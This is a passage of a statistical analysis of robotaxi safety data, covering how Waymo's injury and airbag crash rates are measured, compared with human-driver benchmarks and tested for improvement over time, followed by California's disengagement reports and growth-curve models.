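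Despite these faults, mandatory reports are far better than press coverage. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a public database that relies on media reports. It held 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days and no incidents in 57% of the months. They point out that such a count depends on the amount of use and public interest as well as the true failure rate.

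### Getting the units right

People often express reliability as miles per failure, because a large number seems reassuring, but the arithmetic is easier with failures per mile. In an example Waymo takes from a checklist of good practice for such studies, one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

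A simple average of miles per failure is also misleading. Suppose a fleet drives equal distances in two districts, with 1 crash per million miles in one and 4 in the other. Its overall rate is 2.5 crashes per million miles, or one every 400,000 miles. Averaging the districts' miles per crash, 1 million and 250,000, gives 625,000, which is too high. Doubling times avoid this problem because doubling the distance between failures is the same as halving the rate.

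Another mistake is to compare *crashed vehicles* with *crashes*. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so their rate is 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the fleet also has 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that rate with the human drivers' 0.5 crashes per 100 miles would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as they are.

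National statistics usually list crashes, so it is easy to compare a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles with a human rate that counts crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Kalra and Paddock use crashes, injured people and deaths per mile as benchmarks, which suits their estimate of how much driving a test needs. A comparison of a robotaxi fleet's crash record with a human rate should use crashed vehicles for both.

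Waymo leaves some reportable crashes out of its rates for a similar reason. NHTSA counts a car as involved if it contributed to a crash without touching anyone, for instance by stopping so abruptly that two other cars collided. Police data leave out vehicles that made no contact, so Waymo excludes these crashes too, which makes the comparison with humans fairer. But an engineer interested in planning errors would want to include them.

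Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark by 47%. It makes no such correction for airbag crashes because no estimate exists. Corrections for under-reporting don't matter when comparing a fleet with its own earlier record, provided the company reports its crashes in the same way throughout. A comparison with human drivers also has to match road types, and Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, have calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets.

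### How much a count varies by chance

Suppose a fleet's software and roads stay exactly the same, and it averages 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. In a month of 10 million miles it should have 6.7. The real number will vary, and if crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the probability of exactly k of them follows the *Poisson distribution*:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

where μ is the expected number, here 6.7. The formula gives four crashes or fewer in about one month in five, and ten or more in about one month in seven. A manager who sees ten crashes in March and four in April might credit the April release with a 60% improvement, when nothing has changed.

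The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its expected value, so halving the uncertainty relative to the count takes four times as many crashes.

A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. For a count of x crashes, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is the expected count at which x or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. The upper end is the expected count at which x or fewer would have that chance. Dividing both ends by the miles driven gives an interval for the rate. For Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, the rate interval is about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. For serious injuries, with a count of only three, it is 0.0023 to 0.032 per million miles, and the upper end is 14 times the lower.

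To compare two periods, an analyst needs an interval for the *ratio* of their rates. With x1 crashes in the first period and x2 in the second, over equal miles, an approximate 95% interval is

(x2/x1) × e^(±1.96 √(1/x1 + 1/x2))

If a fleet goes from 40 crashes to 25, the ratio is 0.63, an apparent improvement of over a third, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 1.03. Because the interval includes 1, or no change, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual level. For small counts, an exact method is better. If the rate hasn't changed, each of the 65 crashes is equally likely to fall in either period, so the method calculates how surprising it would be to get 25 heads in 65 coin tosses. Waymo uses a similar method for its percentage reductions.

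Both intervals assume that crashes are independent. If one software fault causes several cars to crash on the same flooded road, the intervals will be too narrow.

The square root in the formula also explains why it is easier to compare robotaxis with humans than with earlier robotaxis. In one of Waymo's examples, its vehicles had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, against a human benchmark based on 17.8 billion miles. The human count is so large that its 1/x term is practically zero, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 34. If those 34 crashes are split between two software versions, both counts are small. The two versions also probably differ much less from each other than Waymo does from the average driver.

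### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a single death to show that their death rate was no worse than the human one. The human rate, F, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the vehicles had that rate, the probability of driving n miles without a death would be

(1 − F)^n ≈ e^(−Fn)

For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%. In other words, vehicles as dangerous as human drivers would have at most one chance in twenty of such a clean record. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 0.05 gives

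n = −ln(0.05) / F = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The same calculation works for other failures. It is called the rule of three, and it divides 3 by the failure rate to be ruled out. Kalra and Paddock get 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles.

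This distance is the minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Showing that the vehicles have a lower death rate than human drivers takes far more miles. If their true rate were 20% lower, a test would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of detecting the difference, and over 11 billion for an 80% chance.

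*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's *Driving to Safety* and other work for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is correct but has little effect on RAND's figures. The figure of 275 million miles doesn't depend on the normal distribution, and Kalra and Paddock use that distribution only for cases with more than 30 expected failures. Their 5 billion miles would include about 43 deaths, which is above that threshold. The inaccuracy matters much more for a count as small as Waymo's three serious-injury crashes.

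*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that RAND treats a vehicle as if nothing were known about it except the miles it has driven. Developers already have evidence from design reviews, simulation and test tracks, and the writer would ask how much the driving adds to it. Suppose a vehicle's death rate is either equal to the human rate or a tenth of it. Someone who initially considers the two equally likely needs 300 million miles without a death to become 95% confident of the lower rate. Someone who initially gives the lower rate an 80% probability needs about 160 million. The earlier evidence nearly halves the required driving, but only for readers who trust the developer's 80% estimate.

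### Detecting an improvement

RAND asked whether a vehicle is safer than a fixed benchmark. Measuring the rate of progress means comparing two periods of the same fleet, and the estimates for both are uncertain. The *power* of such a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

Let r be the second period's true rate divided by the first's, so that r is 0.5 for a halving. Over equal miles, the number of failures needed in the first period is approximately

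x1 = 7.84 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits false alarms and 0.84 gives 80% power. The rest of the formula follows from the interval given above for a ratio, with r × x1 in place of x2. Detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about 49 failures in the first period, and detecting a 20% fall takes about 354. Dividing these counts by the starting failure rate per mile gives the miles needed in the first period.

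| Failure | Rate per million miles | Miles per period to detect a halving | Miles per period to detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-assistance request | 5,000 | 10,000 | 71,000 |
| Any reported collision | 6 | 8 million | 59 million |
| Injury crash | 0.67 | 73 million | 530 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 170 million | 1.2 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 4.5 billion | 32 billion |

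The top row is too optimistic because requests are not independent. One blocked street can produce dozens of them in an hour. The other rows depend on the roads being equally difficult in both periods, which is rarely the case.

A fleet driving 5 million miles a week needs about 15 weeks in each period to detect a halving of injury crashes. It needs two years in each period to detect a 20% fall in injury crashes, and 17 years in each to detect a halving of serious injuries. Once the injury rate has halved, detecting another halving takes twice as many miles.

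If the company replaces its software every two months, each version drives about 43 million miles and has about 29 injury crashes, which puts its rate between 0.45 and 0.97 per million miles. If the next version's rate is 20% lower, the test has only about one chance in eight of detecting the improvement. It would miss even a halving of the rate about four times in ten. By the time the fleet has driven enough miles to compare the two versions reliably, the company will have released several more.

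A significant result can mislead in this situation too. If the first version had 29 crashes, the second would need 15 or fewer to pass the test, an apparent fall of 48%. When the true improvement is 20%, a comparison reaches significance only if luck makes the improvement look more than twice as large. A company that announced only its significant improvements would therefore exaggerate its progress, even if it reported every number accurately.

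### Why Waymo pools its versions

The shortage of crashes, which Waymo gives as its reason for combining all its releases, is therefore a good reason not to evaluate versions individually. Waymo also says that studies of automatic braking and similar systems commonly group several manufacturers' products.

Outsiders would struggle to do the comparison. They would need the miles driven by each version, which NHTSA doesn't collect, and the version involved in each crash. The crash report has a field for the automation version, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep it confidential.

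Pooling old and new miles makes recent changes look smaller. If a fleet drives 200 million miles at 0.8 injury crashes per million, then halves its rate and drives another 70 million, the pooled rate falls only from 0.80 to 0.70. The published total would show a 13% improvement, although the fleet's rate had fallen by 50%.

Waymo says that more miles will make it possible to study shorter periods, but it already has enough to detect a large change between two longer ones. With about 183 injury crashes in all, a comparison between the first and second halves of its miles would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 35% in the injury crash rate.

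## Measuring the change in a driverless fleet's crash rate

Each edition of Waymo's safety page covers all the company's driverless miles since 2020. Waymo doesn't publish separate crash rates for older and newer miles, but readers can estimate them by subtracting one edition's totals from a later edition's, which gives roughly the crashes and miles for the months in between.

### Subtracting one edition from the next

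In its edition for June 2026, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82.12%. Human drivers would therefore have had 841 / 0.8212 = 1,024 injury crashes, which leaves 183 for Waymo. The same method gives 122 Waymo crashes for the December 2025 edition. Adding up the results for each city gives the same two totals, so rounding has probably not distorted them.

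| Miles up to | Total miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 122 | 666 | 0.71 | 3.90 |
| March 2026 | just over 220 | 150–160 | about 860 | about 0.70 | about 3.9 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The row for March is less exact because Waymo (2026), in the blog post that announced those results, rounds the reduction to 82%.

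Between December and June the cumulative rate fell by only 6%. But 63% of the miles in the June total were already in the December total, and they hold the average in place. The rate for the added miles alone is

(183 − 122) / (271.3 − 170.7) = 61 / 100.6 = 0.61 per million miles

The later rate is 15% below the earlier rate of 0.71, a ratio of 0.85. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.62 to 1.15, so the true rate could have fallen by as much as 38% or risen by as much as 15%. With so few crashes, the fall would have to be about 40% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

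Waymo's rate of airbag crashes rose instead, from 0.28 per million miles (48 crashes in the first 170.7 million miles) to 0.32 (32 crashes in the next 100.6 million). The ratio of the two rates is 1.13, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.77. Both measures should have fallen if the software had become much safer, but chance could easily explain why they disagree.

The number of crashes with a serious injury or death stayed at three, so Waymo counted none in the added miles. Human drivers would have had about 20 over those miles. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers but weak evidence that they improved, because even at a constant rate, all three crashes would fall in the first 170.7 million miles about one time in four. Late police reports could also add to the count.

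Waymo left Atlanta out of its December comparison because it had driven too little there, but by June it had added 8.6 million Atlanta miles to its total. Subtracting the December total from the June total counts all of those miles as new, even though some were driven in 2025. Excluding Atlanta, Waymo had 54 injury crashes in 92.0 million added miles, or 0.59 per million. That is 0.82 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13.

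### Changes in what Waymo counts

Subtraction also requires the company to classify crashes the same way in both editions, which it hasn't always done. According to release notes from Waymo (2025), the first edition of the page, in September 2024, used only the injury severity field in the federal reports, so it left out crashes in which somebody reported an injury of unknown severity. The next edition added four of these crashes, as well as one whose report the company had revised and one in which a minibike slid into a Waymo after its rider had fallen off. Waymo credits comments from two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for some of the changes in that edition.

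Six crashes make little difference to a total of 183 but would greatly change the early record. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2023) compared Waymo with human drivers over a distance that would produce about five injury crashes at the company's later rate. Moving one crash into or out of the injury category would change a rate based on five crashes by about 20%. A trend that starts from so few crashes depends too much on how each one is classified.

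The federal reporting change of June 2025 should have had less effect on these figures because, according to later release notes from Waymo (2025), companies must still report every crash that enters the injury and airbag counts. Waymo did stop comparing its total for all property damage with the total for human drivers, because no data on human drivers follow the new rule.

The release notes also describe files that anyone can download. One lists the month and city of each crash, which would allow a finer comparison than the half-year used here. The mileage file gives only running totals by city, so an analyst would have to subtract each edition's totals from the next to get the miles driven in between.

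### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Even with consistent counts, the crash rate could have fallen because the cars moved to easier streets. We can check this against the human benchmark, which estimates how often human drivers crash on the streets where Waymo operates.

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimated total traffic in the counties it serves. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its service uses, excluding freeways. For injury crashes, it then applies the correction for unreported crashes described earlier. The resulting rate covers the whole city or county, but robotaxis spend more time than most cars in dense districts, where people crash more often.

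Since October 2024, Waymo has therefore divided the map into cells of about half a square mile and weighted the human crash rate by its own driving:

B = w1h1 + w2h2 + ... + wnhn

where B is the benchmark, w is the share of Waymo's miles in a cell and h is the human crash rate there. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 in the centre. A fleet that does half its driving in each has a benchmark of 5. If it later does 80% of its driving in the suburbs, the benchmark falls to 3.2.

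On data up to July 2024, the weighting raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, and the benchmark for airbag crashes by 18%. The higher benchmarks make Waymo look better, but the adjustment is right in principle, because without it the comparison would be with drivers on much quieter streets.

The benchmark doesn't correct for time of day. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo's traffic estimates are annual averages that don't show how many people drive at each hour. If the robotaxis did more night driving in 2026 than before, the benchmark would not reflect the added risk.

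### Correcting for driving mix

The benchmark, which is the human rate on the same streets, was 3.90 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's first 170.7 million miles. For the added miles it was (1,024 − 666) / 100.6 = 3.56, or 9% lower. Waymo's own rate fell by 15%, so it fell by only about 7% relative to human drivers.

The same calculation by city shows where the benchmark changed.

| City | Added miles (millions) | Waymo rate to December 2025 | Waymo rate, added miles | Human benchmark to December 2025 | Human benchmark, added miles |
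|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 23.5 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.98 | 1.86 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 28.9 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 7.47 | 5.30 |
| Los Angeles | 29.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Austin | 10.3 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 3.34 | 3.16 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | – | 0.81 | – | 6.44 |

Relative to human drivers, Waymo's injury crash rate in the San Francisco Bay Area fell by about 11%, which could easily be chance. The raw rate fell by 37%, from 41 crashes in 53.5 million miles to 14 in 28.9 million. But during this period Waymo joined its service areas around the Bay into one, its cars did more of their driving outside the dense city, and the human benchmark fell by 29%.

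Waymo wrote in its blog post on the March results that it had expanded into more complex environments, including airports, and that its safety performance remained robust. Airports may well be harder for the software, but overall the added miles were on streets where human drivers have fewer injury crashes. Excluding Atlanta, the benchmark was roughly 3.6 for the first three months of 2026, down from 3.90 earlier, and it fell further in the next three months. Waymo is right to emphasise consistency over improvement, though easier streets may have contributed to that consistency.

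Dividing by the human benchmark can also correct too much. Human drivers have almost three times as many injury crashes per mile in the Bay Area as in Los Angeles, but Waymo has fewer in the Bay Area. Streets that are dangerous for people are evidently not equally dangerous for robotaxis. Waymo's injury rate is about a third of the human rate in Los Angeles and a tenth in the Bay Area. Los Angeles made up 32% of the added miles, not counting Atlanta, compared with 22% of the earlier ones. This shift makes the fleet look worse relative to human drivers, even if its software improves in both places.

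Comparing each city with its own past avoids this problem. If every city except Atlanta had kept its December injury rate, Waymo would have had about 69 crashes in the added miles. It had 54, a ratio of 0.78. If each city had instead kept its December rate *relative to human drivers*, the expected number would be 61 and the ratio 0.89.

| Comparison of injury rates | Ratio of added miles to earlier miles | 95% interval |
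|---|---|---|
| Crashes per mile | 0.85 | 0.62–1.15 |
| Crashes per mile, without Atlanta | 0.82 | 0.60–1.13 |
| Each city with its own past, without Atlanta | 0.78 | 0.57–1.09 |
| Relative to human benchmark | 0.93 | 0.68–1.26 |
| Relative to human benchmark, without Atlanta | 0.97 | 0.71–1.34 |
| Relative to human benchmark, each city with its own past, without Atlanta | 0.89 | 0.64–1.23 |

The best estimate probably lies between 0.78 and 0.89. The lower figure does not correct for the move to easier streets within each city, and the higher one assumes that those streets are easier for Waymo by as much as they are for human drivers. All six intervals include 1, so none of these methods establishes that Waymo's injury rate fell. Analysts should choose the correction before they see the result, because otherwise they could pick a method that gives a 22% reduction if they want to announce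 an improvement, or one that gives 3% if they are sceptical.

The subtraction also assumes that Waymo calculated the benchmark the same way in both editions. If it had revised the human rates for all its miles, the whole revision would appear in the added miles and exaggerate the change there. The files for June 2025 use a benchmark from 2022. As long as Waymo keeps that base year, changes in the benchmark reflect where its cars drove, not changes in human driving.

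### The IIHS study

The IIHS review of federal crash reports covers 2021 to 2024 and uses a benchmark that Waymo didn't build. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the full method and results.

The three researchers read the descriptions of all 736 genuine crashes to decide which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. At least two of them had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They kept the doubtful cases, which makes the robotaxis look worse. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. The judgements are subjective, but they are clearly related to whether the police were involved.

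Of the 159 crashes that passed this test, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. The cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, not counting freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
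|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The figure for Austin comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, so it is very weak evidence. Waymo's own page reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The IIHS study found that injury crashes there were 76% less common for Waymo than for human drivers, which is still a large difference, but it used a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo used 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of that gap. Most of the rest presumably comes from the choice of streets. The IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the city itself during the study period and Waymo's benchmark gives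 dense districts more weight.

Teoh and colleagues also give rates for each year, so their study is one of the few measurements of Waymo's trend made outside the company. In 2023 Waymo had 16 reportable crashes in 9.1 million driverless miles, or 1.75 per million. In 2024 it had 47 in 40.0 million, or 1.18 per million. The rate fell by 33%, which gives a ratio of 2024 to 2023 of 0.67, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.18.

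The mix of cities where Waymo drove also changed between those years. Phoenix's share of the miles fell from 71% to 52%, while the shares of San Francisco and Los Angeles grew. Comparing Phoenix and San Francisco each with its own past gives a larger fall in the crash rate, 40%, but the interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one runs from 0.33 to 1.09, which still just includes no change.

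The injury crash rate fell more steeply, from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 (6 crashes) to 0.20 (8 crashes in more than four times as many miles). This is suggestive but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because the exact method gives a probability of about 6% for a difference at least this large in either direction if the rate had not changed. The fall looks significant under the approximate method, whose interval for the ratio of the two rates excludes 1. The study also lists seven Waymo crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which are not in these counts.

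The human crash rates are unreliable for measuring the change between those two years. Estimated traffic in Phoenix fell by almost a fifth in 2024 while the number of crashes stayed about the same, so the human crash rate appeared to jump. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the traffic data or a change in how the state reports it. The apparent jump has little effect on their four-year comparison, but dividing Waymo's yearly rates by these human rates would introduce a false trend.

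Adding companies' crash counts together would be just as misleading. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 38 reportable driverless crashes in 2023 before it stopped driverless operation that October. The combined total for Waymo and Cruise fell from 54 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, although Waymo's own count nearly tripled as it drove more miles. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its miles by month, location and operating mode, which would allow a proper comparison for the whole industry.

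### How fast the estimated improvement is

To turn these ratios into a speed, an analyst needs the time between the two periods. IIHS puts Waymo's total at about 50 million miles at the end of 2024, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) puts it at 127 million at the end of September 2025. Waymo therefore reached the halfway point of its first 170.7 million miles around May 2025. It reached the halfway point of the added miles roughly eleven months later, at about the end of March 2026.

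If injury crashes per mile fell by between 11% and 22% in those eleven months, and kept falling at the same rate, the average distance between injury crashes would double every two and a half to five and a half years. This range reflects only the difference between the two corrections. Allowing for chance variation in the number of crashes, the data are also consistent with a doubling time of little more than a year, or with no improvement.

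The fall of 40% between 2023 and 2024 was faster by the calendar, but Waymo's total mileage was also growing much faster. The halfway point of its driving in 2023 came at a total of about 5 million miles, and that of 2024 at about 30 million. If failures follow a power law in miles, as in the formula E = E0 + kD^(−a) with no floor, the exponent is

a = −ln(0.60) / ln(30/5.4) ≈ 0.30

For the later periods, the halfway points are about 85 million and 221 million miles, and the ratios of 0.78 and 0.89 give exponents of 0.26 and 0.12. All these estimates are plausible given the laboratory studies' exponents of 0.19 to 0.40, but they are far too uncertain to show whether progress per mile slowed. The uncertainty range for each exponent includes zero, and the estimates for the two pairs of periods use different kinds of crash.

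### What kinds of crash remain

The exponent would stay constant only if better software could keep reducing the crashes that remain, and Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes by type gives reason to doubt that it can.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, to June 2026 | Waymo, added since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 31 |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 12 |
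| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 5 |
| Lateral, such as sideswipes | 68 | 12 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 2 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 2 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 2 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 0 |

The listed types account for 167 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Intersection crashes are by far the largest category for human drivers, but Waymo has 96% fewer of them. It has only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, so these make up almost half of its total.

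In most rear-end crashes, the other driver hits the robotaxi. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, NHTSA, 2026) reviews federal reports from all companies up to June 2025. In 256 of the 262 rear-end crashes with no safety driver aboard, the other vehicle struck the driverless car. In the remaining 6, the driverless car struck the other vehicle. The driverless car was standing still in 78% of the cases where it was hit. Most of these crashes were minor, so the shares might differ among injury crashes.

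The IIHS study shows the same pattern in more serious crashes. In two-vehicle collisions, driverless Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Per mile, Waymos hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second difference narrowly misses statistical significance. If it is real, the software also has some influence over how often Waymos are hit from behind, perhaps because it brakes earlier and more gently, though it can do very little about an inattentive driver when the car is stopped at a red light.

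If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except front-to-rear ones, and those stayed at their present rate, the total would fall from 0.67 to 0.32 per million miles. The average distance between injury crashes would only slightly more than double. Front-to-rear crashes would then act like the floor E0 in the scaling formula, although the floor would drop if other people's cars got better automatic brakes.

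The rates for the added miles fit this picture only loosely. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 8% per mile and all others by 22%, and chance could explain either change. Secondary crashes rose from 0.06 to 0.12 per million miles, which would be alarming if it continued. But with nine categories and so few crashes in each, one is likely to change sharply by chance.

An engineer would prefer to count only crashes that the software helped to cause, but these are so rare that a change in their rate takes longer to detect. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo vehicle was the main contributor, or might have been, in 10 of its 64 reportable driverless crashes, or 0.2 such crashes per million miles. Detecting a halving of this rate would take about 245 million miles in each period, more than three times as many as for injury crashes.

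### Objections to the comparison

Several objections to Waymo's figures concern the human benchmark. A flawed benchmark can still give the right trend, because any error that affects both periods equally cancels out when one period's figure is divided by the other's. The objections that matter most for measuring the trend are therefore about things that changed between the periods.

Waymo compiled the benchmark and published the results itself, which is the most obvious complaint about them. The company replies that its methods passed peer review and that anyone can reproduce the figures from public files. IIHS provides better support for the results because its researchers chose their own human-driver data and judged the crashes themselves. They found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is partly luck, given how much the human crash rates differ,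 and both results depend on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports.

Another objection is that the comparison is between new cars and an older human-driven fleet. Waymo cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers overall and 90% less frequent than for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference. They explain even less of the trend, unless Waymo's own cars became much safer in a crash between the two periods.

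The human benchmark also includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo defends including them because it wants to know whether its service reduces crashes compared with present traffic. Teoh and colleagues accept that as one legitimate question, but add that beating the average driver does not make a system safe. The choice of benchmark hardly matters for measuring progress, as long as Waymo keeps it the same.

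Empty cars are a more serious problem for the trend. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in reportable crashes had nobody aboard. Crashes with an empty car involved a known or possible injury 19% of the time, compared with 45% when the car carried passengers. If the share of crashes with an empty car rose from 48% to 60%, injury crashes would fall by about 10% with no change in the driving. That is as large as the improvement left after correcting for easier streets. Such a rise would also be consistent with the airbag rate, which doesn't depend on passengers and did not fall. Waymo could settle the question by publishing its miles with and without passengers.

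Freeways could also distort the trend. Neither benchmark includes them, and none of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on one, because the driverless cars did not use freeways at the time. Waymo says it still has few freeway miles and focuses on surface streets for now. Freeways usually have fewer injury crashes per mile, so if the total included freeway miles, the fleet's rate would fall as freeway driving grew. Separate rates for the two kinds of road would prevent this.

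## Fitting a growth curve to California's disengagement reports

Waymo's driverless cars have had too few crashes for analysts to tell how fast the company improved. Disengagements (switches from automated to human control) are much more common, and companies that tested cars in California reported theirs to the state for about ten years. Analysts therefore have enough events to fit a growth curve, a formula for how the failure rate changes as testing continues, though fewer disengagements may not mean better driving.

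### What companies had to report

California's testing rules date from 2014. Seven manufacturers had to file the first disengagement reports by 1 January 2016, according to ITS International's *Autonomous car data released* (2016). Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement counted if the technology detected a failure or if the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. For cars without a driver, a deactivation counted if it was necessary for safety.

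Each annual report covered December to November. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the cause and who or what initiated it. The company also gave each car's monthly miles in autonomous mode.

The reports covered only cars with testing permits. Companies didn't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which they need for a paid robotaxi service, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). This exemption eventually left out most of the driving. All companies together logged about 23 million test miles in the three years to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous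 Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

New rules ended disengagement reporting on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the replacements, along with collision reports in the federal format.

| New report | Which cars | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Testing with a driver; Level 3 cars in deployment | Human takeovers after a malfunction that stops the system driving reliably |
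| Hard braking | All testing | Sharp braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |
| Immobilisations | Driverless testing and deployment | Stops in a traffic lane that end only when a human drives or retrieves the car |
| Miles | All testing and deployment | Distance travelled |

The first monthly reports were due from 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports by 30 September. None of the new measures continues the old annual series, which ends with the report for the year to November 2025.

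### Progress per mile and progress per year

The *power-law model* relates the failure rate to the total distance driven:

failure rate = kD^(−a)

This is the earlier scaling formula without a floor, and D now means miles driven instead of training data. Reliability engineers call it the Duane model or, in its statistical form, the Crow-AMSAA model. As with training data, halving the rate at a = 0.3 takes about ten times the miles.

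The formula gives the current failure rate, which is lower than the average over all the miles so far because the average includes the early failures. The total number of failures from the first mile to mile D is kD^(1−a)/(1−a). Dividing this by D gives the average rate, and the current rate is 1 − a times that average. At a = 0.3 it is 70% of the average, so an analyst who mistakes the average for the current rate will overestimate the current rate by 43%.

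The *log-linear model* uses the calendar instead:

failure rate = r0 × e^(βt)

where r0 is the rate at the start, t is the time in months and β is the monthly slope. If β is −0.05, the rate falls by about 5% every month and by 45% in a year. It falls by the same proportion whether the fleet drives a thousand miles that month or a million.

The power law therefore describes learning per mile, and the log-linear model describes progress per year. But if a fleet's total miles grow at a constant percentage rate, so that D = D0 × e^(gt), the power law becomes

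failure rate = kD0^(−a) × e^(−agt)

which is a log-linear model with β = −ag. For example, if a fleet's total miles grow tenfold every year and a is 0.3, its failure rate halves every year. Both models fit its record perfectly.

The log-linear model and the power law disagree once annual mileage stops growing. If the fleet has driven 10 million miles and adds 10 million a year from now on, the log-linear model predicts that the failure rate after three years will be 12.5% of the present rate, while the power law predicts 66%. The record so far gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

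The two models can be told apart only when mileage growth changes, which has happened several times in California. Test miles fell by about 800,000, to nearly 2 million, in the year covered by CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021). They reached 9.07 million in the year to November 2023 (The Robot Report, *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023*, 2024), then fell to 4.50 million the next year. But the mix of companies also changed. In late 2023, for example, Cruise lost its permit to test without a driver. A test of the two models would therefore have to follow one company through a slowdown.

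### Four companies between 2017 and 2019

In 2022, Jie Min, Yili Hong and two colleagues published a study of disengagements at Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as *recurrent events*, which can happen to the same vehicle many times. In Min's model, a vehicle's expected disengagements are its mileage multiplied by a baseline rate that changes over time.

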